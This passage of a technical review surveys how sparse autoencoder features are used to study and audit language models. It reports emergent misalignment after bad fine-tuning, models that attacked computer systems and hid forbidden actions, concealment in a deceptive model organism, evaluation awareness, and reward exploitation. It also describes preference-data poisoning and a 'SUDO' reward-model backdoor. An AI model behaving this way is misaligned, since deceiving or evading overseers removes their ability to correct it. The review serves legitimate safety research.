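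In the first game, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again. Only the second choice earned a reward, so choosing well required looking beyond the immediate reward. Demircan and colleagues ran the game 100 times for 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Llama 3 70B often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed at about chance. Of the simple models the researchers tested, Q-learning best predicted Llama's choices, with a score of 2,729 (lower is better). A version that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a model that just repeated past choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance.

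The researchers trained a separate SAE for each of Llama's 80 layers, using 18,000 hidden states from variants of the game, and correlated every feature with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. The best match, a feature in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when a reward or a move to a new state was unexpected, including when the researchers changed the rules halfway through.

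A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature accounts for only about a third of the variation in the TD error. It was also the best match in a search through 80 SAEs, so the correlation could be partly due to chance. The causal test is better evidence. Before each choice, the researchers replaced the layer-34 hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction and set this one feature to zero. Llama played significantly worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Doing the same to the layer-34 feature with the lowest TD correlation did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Both versions used the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't explain the difference. But the control feature may rarely fire, in which case removing it would do little, whatever it represents. A control feature that fired as often as the TD feature would have been a stricter test.

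The result held up in two other tasks:

- In a 5 × 5 grid, Llama had to predict the moves of 50 Q-learning agents looking for a goal. The researchers removed four features, each from a different layer and with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while removing four control features from the same layers barely changed them.
- In a task without any rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named nodes and had to predict the next node. TD learning can also be used to learn which nodes tend to follow which. Features matched this kind of TD error (correlation up to 0.60) much better than they matched plain surprise at the next node (0.18). Removing the best TD feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Each node leads to about four others, so even a perfect predictor would only be right about a quarter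 of the time.

In the last task, the TD correlations recovered soon after the layer where the researchers removed the feature, so Llama does not seem to depend on a single feature for this signal.

Unlike a feature that fires on faulty code, the TD error measures how far a reward differed from what was expected, and it is positive when things went better than expected. The SAEs are also of little use on other tasks because each was trained on only one. Demircan and colleagues say that finding such features in arbitrary tasks would require SAEs trained on much more varied data.

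### Finding the pairs that teach safety

*SAFER* uses the features of a reward model to inspect the preference data the model was trained on. The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on about 102,000 pairs of responses, in which the preferred response was usually the safer one. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states from three quarters of the way through the reward model. They trained it first on 100 million tokens of web text, then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data, which they chose because safety tends to depend on whole sentences rather than single words.

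They then added up each feature's activations over all preferred responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and computed a contrast score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 800 and 200 scores 600/1,100, or about 0.55. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores about 0.03, even though it fired only on preferred responses.

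GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. As a check, people and GPT-4o both rated 500 randomly chosen features. Their ratings matched over 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

The top feature, number 1472, has a positive contrast (0.59), so it fires more on the preferred responses, which should be the safer ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as firing on content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps it fires on refusals that name the harm they are declining to help with, in which case "promotes" is the wrong word. The researchers also say that the reward model preferred one response because of this feature. Their evidence is a difference in activation, which doesn't show how much the feature changed the reward, because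 the SAE is well below the reward head.

The method then scores each pair. For each response, it adds the activations of the kept features with positive contrasts, subtracts those with negative contrasts, and divides by the response's length in tokens. The pair's score is the preferred response's result minus the rejected one's. For example, a preferred response of 100 tokens with 30 units of activation on the positive features and 5 on the negative ones gets 0.25. A rejected response of 200 tokens with 10 and 50 units gets −0.20. The pair's score is therefore 0.45, which makes it a clear example for teaching safety.

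To test the scores, the researchers edited the data and trained new reward models on it. In the poisoning test, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the highest-scoring pairs. In the cleaning test, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. For comparison, they also edited pairs chosen at random and pairs chosen by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. The table shows the results for the 1B model on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher.

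| Change to the preference data | Safety | General chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| Swap 5%, chosen at random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| Swap 5%, chosen by features | 71.76 | 91.34 |
| Remove 4%, chosen at random | 92.97 | 91.06 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by reward gap | 92.84 | 88.83 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by features | 94.20 | 90.77 |

In the poisoning experiment, swapping only 0.5% of the pairs (about 500), selected using the features, lowered the safety score to 83.11. The damage was specific to safety, whereas swapping pairs selected by reward gap hurt general chat even more than safety. This is strong evidence that the features identify pairs from which the reward model learns about safety.

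The benefit of cleaning the data is much less certain. The best gain was 1.9 points for the 1B model and 1.6 for the 3B model. Swapping a random 0.5% of the labels, which should if anything do slight harm, raised the 1B model's safety score by 0.9 points and its chat score by 2.5, so results clearly vary by a point or two between training runs. The method did have the highest safety score at all five removal rates in both models, but the paper gives two different values for its safety score at 8% removal in different tables, 93.38 and 92.86 for the 1B model and 95.95 and 94.83 for the 3B model.

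Neither comparison method is designed specifically to find safety-related pairs. An ordinary text classifier for harmful content, or GPT-4o reading the pairs directly, might have found the same pairs without an SAE.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know how two models differ, for example before and after tuning. They usually compare perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next in a text. But an average over a large body of text can hide the kinds of text where the weaker model does better.

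Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, used an SAE to find where two language models differ. For each word in a corpus of about 80 million words, they took a 768-number embedding (a vector that represents the word in its context) from a separate model, Longformer, instead of using the two models' hidden states. They then appended the probabilities that the two models gave to the word. An SAE could ignore two numbers out of 770 and still rebuild the vector well, so they scaled up the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude.

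The SAE has 3,000 features, and on average 50 are active for each word. For each feature, the researchers collected up to 50 words on which it fired most strongly. They kept the feature if the two models' probabilities for these words typically differed by more than 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than about 2.7 times the other. The second rule catches differences on rare words, where one model may give a probability of 0.003 and the other 0.001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the features and checked its labels in a second pass, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones.

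The results often didn't match the differences in perplexity. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a much worse perplexity than the base version (13.9 against 9.9), but 17 of the 26 features that separated them marked text where the chat version was better, such as narrative styles, web markup and some common phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity, but comparing them produced the most features. Larger models were better than smaller ones at archaic spelling and dialect.

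Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether these differences appear in the models' output. They generated 500 texts with each of the two 13B base models and counted eight strings chosen based on the features. Six of the eight differed significantly in the expected direction, but three of those six had p-values of 0.02 or 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. The old spelling "to-morrow" appeared in none of these texts. In a larger set of 5,000, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

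A developer can use these features to find where a model predicts badly, but not why, because they describe the text rather than the model's internal state. To look for a cause, researchers have to compare hidden states. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies an effect called emergent misalignment that an earlier group had discovered. Tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, a model tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

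Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining data. They then searched for the cause in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad tuning, and ranked features by how much their average activation rose. They averaged these rises over nine models, each tuned on a different kind of wrong answer, and kept the top 1,000 features.
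2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each feature, which means adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the hidden state of every token. They kept the features that produced the most malicious answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They steered the badly tuned models in the opposite direction, to see whether this reduced the malicious answers.
4. They read the texts on which the ten remaining features fired most strongly.

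The strongest feature, number 10 in the ranking, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction. They suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads.

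Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

The most relevant result for error signals comes from models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. With 6,000 training examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive in other tests.

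Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona feature because it rose in models with exactly this kind of misalignment, so their result doesn't show that it can find problems nobody knows about. When they ranked features on the tuning data alone, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came out in the top 100. But they still needed an evaluation that triggers the misbehaviour to confirm which features cause it. They also don't know how often such a feature would rise in a harmless model. They describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the behaviour, another model could readily detect it, and the tuning was short enough for an SAE trained on pretraining text to still fit the tuned model.

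OpenAI has since published two follow-ups. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features that fell most after tuning on bad advice. Several relate to a helpful assistant persona, and the researchers found that these are causally linked to aligned behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses attribution methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

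### Audits by developers

Anthropic uses this kind of inspection to examine its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, and now focuses on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so.

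In informal research notes, Anthropic describes how researchers usually use SAEs in this work. They first find transcripts in which a model did something worrying, then look for important features that were active in them. These features often correspond to broader tendencies, such as distress or an awareness of being evaluated. So the search typically starts from behaviour that someone has already noticed, as it did with GPT-4o.

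System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, now include some of this work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how the model's internal representations changed during training. It also reports experiments that suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness and measured the effect on its behaviour in test scenarios, including honeypots, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The logic is similar to that of Demircan and colleagues' causal test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, it should behave worse when researchers suppress that recognition.

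Another system card from Anthropic covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. It also analyses the model's overly aggressive actions, including the "dual role" of "transgressive action" features and how later training affected such actions.

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a commercial model this way, but they can study a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applies a public SAE to a deceptive model organism released by Anthropic and compares responses in which the model hides its behaviour with responses in which it admits it. Forty-three features differed between the two groups, even after a strict correction for testing many features at once, and the difference reappeared in separately released datasets. It disappeared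 when the analysis averaged activations over the whole conversation, including the user's messages, instead of using only the model's responses. Some of the 43 features reflected language patterns that the model had before the deceptive training and that the training strengthened.

The follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, compares three checkpoints of the same model. Training the model to exploit flaws in its reward did not produce the features associated with deflecting questions. They appeared only after adversarial training against attempts to expose the model. Because these features track concealment, an inspector who relied on them would have missed the exploitation at the earlier checkpoints.

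Ordinary text descriptions are an alternative to SAE features for auditing models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one language model to describe a hidden state and a second to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to improve the reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, because training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

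## Detecting errors from features, compared with simpler detectors

An error detector has to judge outputs that nobody has checked, whereas inspecting a model usually begins with behaviour someone has already noticed. Hidden states hold so much information about a text that features computed from them can often separate right outputs from wrong ones to some degree. Whether that is useful depends on how well a simpler detector does on the same data.

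The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Training with GRPO produces thousands of responses, each with a reward attached. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used these rewards to choose the training text for an SAE, hoping it would learn features of good reasoning. They took responses from a public pool with rewards between −1 and 3, and counted a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and at most 0.5 as bad. They also dropped very short, repetitive or canned responses, so that the bad group wouldn't just be broken text. The final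 set had 1,000 responses of each kind.

They then trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states from layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used the reward only to select the training texts and kept the standard training loss. Training was very short, at 500 steps with a batch size of 16.

The researchers used the silhouette score to test whether the features separate the two groups. A point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the points in its own group and b is its average distance to the points in the other group. The overall score is the average over all points. A point at an average distance of 1 from its own group and 5 from the other scores 0.8. A score near 0 means the groups overlap.

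On the full code the silhouette was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that individually separated the groups with a silhouette above 0.1, and compressed them with UMAP, a method for reducing data to a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together. The silhouette rose to 0.79, but they measured it on the same responses they had used to choose the features. Even if no feature were related to reasoning, about 8 out of 16,384 would differ between the groups by more than 3.5 standard errors by chance.

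The more important check was whether the groups differ in some simpler way. The researchers trained classifiers on the plain text using TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that appear in few texts. They also tried three structural cues: response length, whether the reasoning block was closed, and whether the response had a boxed final answer.

| What the classifier could use | AUC in cross-validation |
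|---|---|
| Full text | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Text without digits | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| Text without answer and structure cues | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Text without digits or cues | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, closed block and boxed answer only | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

On held-out responses, the text classifier scored 0.75. The phrases that most strongly marked a response as good were "boxed", "final answer" and "therefore". A boxed answer appeared in 99% of good responses and 69% of bad ones, and the reasoning block was closed in 100% of good responses and 83% of bad ones. Labelling a response good whenever it has a boxed answer would therefore give an AUC of about 0.65, without using the reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation between good and bad responses reflects whether the response reached a complete, well-formed answer.

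The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The three-cue result has an error of ±0.20, so it could be close to chance. Removing the answer and structure cues from the text barely lowered the classifier's score, which we wouldn't expect if the classifier relied mostly on those cues. Other differences, such as the topic or difficulty of the question, might also affect the wording. Still, a simple word count can tell the groups apart, so separating them doesn't show that a feature tracks reasoning.

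The researchers also ran a public SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text without using the reward. It gave a silhouette of 0.012 on the full code. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and its 50 most different features scored only 0.02 after UMAP. The researchers take this as evidence that the 0.79 comes from fitting an SAE to these particular responses.

A classifier can still work when the silhouette is low. Suppose each text has 1,000 numbers that vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages differ by 2 in just one of them. The other 999 account for most of the distance between texts, so the silhouette is about 0.001, but a detector that uses only the number that differs has an AUC of 0.92. It would have been more direct to train a classifier on the public SAE's features, and to report a held-out AUC for the new SAE's features to compare with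 the text classifier's 0.75.

Nagilla and colleagues also acknowledge that they did single runs without error bars on the SAE results, used small evaluation sets, and treated reward as a stand-in for reasoning quality. They didn't train an SAE the same way on unfiltered responses, which would show whether filtering by reward made any difference. Two of the selected features were interpretable. One fires on mathematical symbols, and the other on words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", along with some common function words. The researchers don't claim that either feature causes good reasoning.

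### Strong baselines on many tasks

One dataset isn't enough to show whether SAE features make good detectors in general. Kantamneni and colleagues compared features with other methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used hidden states from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw states, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, and compared these with logistic regression trained on selected SAE features.

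To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUC for each task and recorded its test AUC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test scores because validation scores are noisy, and a method that wins by luck will do worse on new data.

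The result was the same when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels, although features were supposed to help in these harder conditions.

They also tested eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The feature that o1 had ranked first based on its label had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase, and its label didn't indicate this.

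Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why some earlier work found an advantage for features. An Anthropic experiment on a single dataset had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than raw-state probes. It took each feature's maximum over all tokens in the text, then did the same for each position of the raw hidden state. This suits features much better than raw positions, which mix many concepts. A better way to combine raw states is to learn which tokens matter:

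score = Σ a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the hidden state at token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector v is used to predict the property from x_t.

How often SAE probes beat raw-state probes depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. When SAE probes used maximums over all tokens and raw-state probes still used only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 randomly chosen datasets. When both could use either the last token or all of them, the figure fell to 8.7%.

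Features did better in one narrower test. CoLA is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the examples where the label seemed wrong. A single feature that fires on ungrammatical text did better than a probe on 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression on raw states. This makes sense, since a probe trained on wrong labels can learn the mistakes, while the SAE learned its feature without labels. But logistic regression could also find the mislabelled sentences.

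The study also found a confound similar to that of the boxed answers. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when it was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

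### Harmful intent, and a dispute about the test

Smith and colleagues studied how to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, which matters directly for safety. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as counting the words in a text. To test generalisation, they used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless purposes.

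A linear probe on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B's chat version was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they worked on similar test data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalised significantly worse than one trained on the hidden states, which suggests that the reconstruction error contained part of the signal.

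The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless prompts came from sources with different formatting, for example in how often the prompts ended with brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes, since the probes might otherwise have learned to rely on them. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time.

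After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team moved resources away from basic SAE research. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later focus on work it can test on concrete tasks in today's models, rather than on fully reverse-engineering those models.

Sam Marks (not the Marks of the earlier feedback studies) objected to the conclusion in a public exchange with the team, arguing that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break hidden states down into the right concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because a classifier restricted to a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses the whole hidden state. On this view, the negative result is evidence against the idea that restricting classifiers this way helps them generalise, but only weak evidence about SAEs.

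The DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap matters. If SAE probes had come close to linear probes, the result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The team also stressed that it had changed its mind because of several failures on different tasks, not just this one.

Sam Marks considers it a fairer test to have a person read the features and remove the ones that shouldn't matter. He did this with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, removing gender-related features without any labelled data on gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

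Neither side showed SAE features beating a linear probe on a known property with plenty of labelled examples. The two sides disagree about how often labelled data will fail to separate the right cue from a misleading one. Kantamneni and colleagues' follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, also leaves room for more ambitious SAE research, but cautions that this doesn't mean current SAEs are great.

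### Unsupported claims in generated answers

A later, more positive result concerns hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. The answer is unfaithful if it contradicts the documents or adds something they don't support, even if the addition is true. Earlier work studied features of hallucination more generally. For example, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) examined how models represent whether they know about a person or thing.

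*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called RAGLens. It runs the language model over the question, the documents and the answer, computes the SAE features at every token of the answer, and keeps only the highest activation of each feature. It then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer contains a hallucination. If half of all answers contain hallucinations, and a feature fires on 80% of those and 20% of the others, knowing whether it fires provides about 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to be certain.

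The detector keeps the 1,000 best features and combines them in a generalised additive model:

log-odds of a hallucination = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + ...

Each f is a curve learned from human-labelled answers. Unlike a weight in a linear head, the curve can stay flat at low activations and then rise sharply. The detector still sums the contributions, so a person can see which features led to a warning and which tokens activated them.

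The researchers compared RAGLens with 20 other detectors on two datasets of answers written by Llama 2. The table gives RAGLens's AUC and that of the best other method in each case.

| Dataset and model | RAGLens | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 |

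These comparisons involve different classifiers and training procedures, so they don't show how much the SAE contributes. To test this, Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with positions of the raw hidden state in Llama 2 7B and kept the rest of the method the same. The raw states did about as well as the features when many were used, but their performance fell faster as fewer were used, especially on two datasets that each cover a single task.

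The SAE helps here by packing the signal into fewer numbers, which makes the detector easier to read but not more accurate. Even this comparison favours the SAE, because the raw-state detector uses only selected single positions, whereas a linear probe would combine all 4,096.

A second test in the paper makes the role of sparsity less clear. It compared feature values from before and after the activation function, which sets most features to zero. With Llama 3.2 1B, the values from before the function did better on all three datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 78.1% against 76.1% on RAGTruth and 68.7% against 56.4% on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries. These values are linear functions of the hidden state, so the better version of the detector uses the SAE as a large collection of already trained linear probes, without the sparse code.

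Taking the maximum over the answer also raises a question about length. Xiong and colleagues show mathematically that the maximum is informative when a feature fires rarely but at different rates in faithful and unfaithful answers. For an answer of T tokens, the information is about

(π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2)) × T (p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where π is the share of unfaithful answers, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the feature fires on any one token in unfaithful and faithful answers, and p̄ is the average of the two. With 100 tokens, equal shares, and firing rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, this comes to about 0.012 bits. One such feature is almost useless, which is why the detector needs many of them.

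The derivation assumes that faithful and unfaithful answers have the same length. If unfaithful answers are longer, a feature unrelated to faithfulness will look informative. For example, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires at least once in 9.5% of 100-token answers but 18.1% of 200-token answers. None of the 20 comparison methods is a classifier based on length or word counts, so the results don't rule out the kind of confound that Nagilla and colleagues found.

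Other evidence suggests that at least some of the features track faithfulness itself. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on precise numbers that the documents don't support. In a news summary, the model wrote that a medal's eligibility had been renewed from "January 1, 2021", and the feature fired on the date because the article gave no year. When the researchers added 2021 to the article, the activation dropped significantly, and when they added 2023, it stayed high. The answer was the same each time, so its length and wording can't explain the difference. But the researchers show this for only three examples of one feature, so it may not hold for most of the 1,000 features.

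The detector also transferred unevenly between datasets. The Llama 2 7B version had an AUC of 0.80 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, when trained on RAGTruth, which covers summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data. When trained on AggreFact, it scored 0.53 on RAGTruth, close to guessing. Xiong and colleagues emphasise that the detector usually beat the model's own step-by-step judgement, but Llama 2's own judgements were also close to guessing, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.57.

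Finally, the researchers told Llama 2 7B that its answer contained hallucinations, with or without marking the suspicious passages, and asked for a revision. Human raters found hallucinations in 71% of 45 original answers, 62% of the revisions after a general warning and 56% after a warning with marked passages. On 450 answers, three language models acting as judges found smaller drops of about 4 to 6 percentage points with marked passages. Marking random passages, or passages chosen by a detector without an SAE, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the features.

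### Reward models with unstable preferences

Detectors can also look for errors in the reward model itself. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a student project at ETH Zürich, defines an instability as a change to a pair of responses that preserves their content and how people would rank them, but reverses the order of the reward model's scores. If y_w is the better response and y_l the worse, then R(x, y_w) > R(x, y_l) before the change and R(x̃, ỹ_w) < R(x̃, ỹ_l) after it, where tildes mark the changed versions.

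The study creates such changes in three ways. For paraphrases, it finds the five tokens in each response that affect the reward most, has GPT-4o reword the text at those points, and repeats this until the scores flip, up to 15 times. For pattern injection, it adds a warning ("This response may be harmful or misleading") to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. For backdoors, it uses a reward model deliberately trained on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

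With a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrasing flipped 41% of the harmlessness pairs that the model had originally scored correctly, and injection flipped 36%. The backdoor flipped 92.5% in the poisoned model. Injection may not always count as an instability, because people might also think less of an answer that ends by warning that it may be misleading.

To detect flipped pairs, the researchers average each feature's activation over the tokens of a response. They take the absolute difference between the two responses' averages, feature by feature, and pass the result to a small neural network. They trained the same network on raw hidden states, along with two further baselines. These are the accuracies for the poisoned model on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness:

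| Detector | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw states | 49.2% | 81.0% | 53.3% |
| Neural network on principal components | 48.6% | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Neural network on raw states | 51.4% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| Neural network on SAE features | 92.7% | 98.2% | 92.7% |

These are by far the largest gains for SAE features in any of these comparisons, but the raw-state results are suspiciously bad. Under injection, every flipped pair contains one of five known warnings and one of five known endorsements, so a simple text search should find nearly all of them. The raw-state detector gets only 74% right, so it has probably lost information before it reaches the classifier. That information must be in the hidden states, because the SAE computes its features from them.

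Averaging over tokens is a likely cause of the SAE features' advantage. In a long response, a short warning at the end barely changes the average hidden state. A feature that fires only on warnings is zero everywhere else, so its average still clearly shows whether one occurred. The results on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions with mostly short answers, fit this explanation. The raw-state networks detected injections with 97% to 98% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 69% to 79% on Anthropic HH. The SAE features' advantage on TruthfulQA was at most 3 points. The weighted average that Kantamneni and colleagues used for raw states would be a fairer baseline. The researchers also trained their SAEs on Anthropic HH, where the SAE advantage was largest.

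The principal-component detector had an AUC of 0.33 on backdoors, which is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that every flipped pair has an almost identical original with the opposite label. A random split can put the original in the training data and the flipped version in the test data, so a classifier that memorises its examples mislabels the flipped version.

The SAE detector learned to tell changed pairs from unchanged ones, so it may also partly recognise how the researchers made the changes. They tested this with the Llama-based reward model. When Claude instead of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, the SAE detector's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, though its AUC was still 0.90. With new warnings and endorsements that shared no vocabulary with the old ones, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. The raw-state detector stayed near chance in both tests. So the features captured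 something more general than GPT-4o's style or the original phrases, but the scores in the table overstate how well the SAE detector would work on unfamiliar changes.

### Repairing the flipped scores

The same study uses the features to correct the reward model without retraining it. The first method, feature steering, finds the 200 features whose average activation rises most when the researchers change the responses. It then replaces the hidden state with

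x̂ + Σ (η − 1) z_i d_i

where the sum runs over those 200 features. Setting η to 0 deletes them, and a negative value reverses their effect. The main experiments use −0.001, which practically deletes them.

The second method, residual correction, keeps the hidden state and adds a correction c to the reward. A learned linear head computes c from all the features. In flipped pairs, the head is trained to make the better response score at least 1 higher than the worse one after correction. Training also penalises any correction to unchanged responses. Suppose a flipped pair scores 1.0 for the better response and 1.4 for the worse. Corrections of +0.5 and −0.3 would give 1.5 and 1.1, which restores the right order but leaves a gap of only 0.4, so training would still push the scores further apart.

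The researchers tested both methods against controls on the poisoned model. The table shows how many of the flipped Anthropic HH pairs each method put back in the right order.

| Method | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 200 selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Delete 200 random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Learned correction from SAE features | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |
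| Learned correction from raw states | 18.6% | 74.9% | 14.0% |

The backdoor result is the most convincing. Deleting random features hardly helped, so the selected features must account for most of the backdoor's effect. For paraphrases, deleting the selected features did no better than deleting random ones. The paraphrasing procedure stops as soon as the scores flip, so many of these pairs are probably only just in the wrong order, and almost any disturbance will correct the order of some of them.

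The learned correction also did better with SAE features than with raw states, but the margin was 7 to 17 points, much smaller than in detection. On injections, the raw-state version repaired three quarters of the pairs.

Corrections also sometimes reverse pairs that were already right. With the Llama-based reward model on Anthropic HH, the learned correction repaired 81.3% of injected pairs and broke 3.9% of unchanged ones. Among pairs that the reward model originally got right, it therefore repairs more than it breaks if at least 4.6% contain such an injection. For paraphrases, it repaired 20.5% and broke 6.2%, so at least 23% of the pairs would have to be paraphrases chosen to flip the scores for the correction to help overall.

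On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correction barely changed the Llama-based model's accuracy, which was 87.0% before, 87.1% after training on paraphrases and 86.4% after training on injections. Feature steering reduced accuracy more. In the paraphrase setting, it lowered this model's score to 81.4% and that of a reward model based on Qwen3-4B from 83.0% to 59.6%. Steering passes every hidden state through the SAE, so some of this loss may come from reconstruction error rather than from deleting the 200 features.

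## Reward models built from or corrected with features

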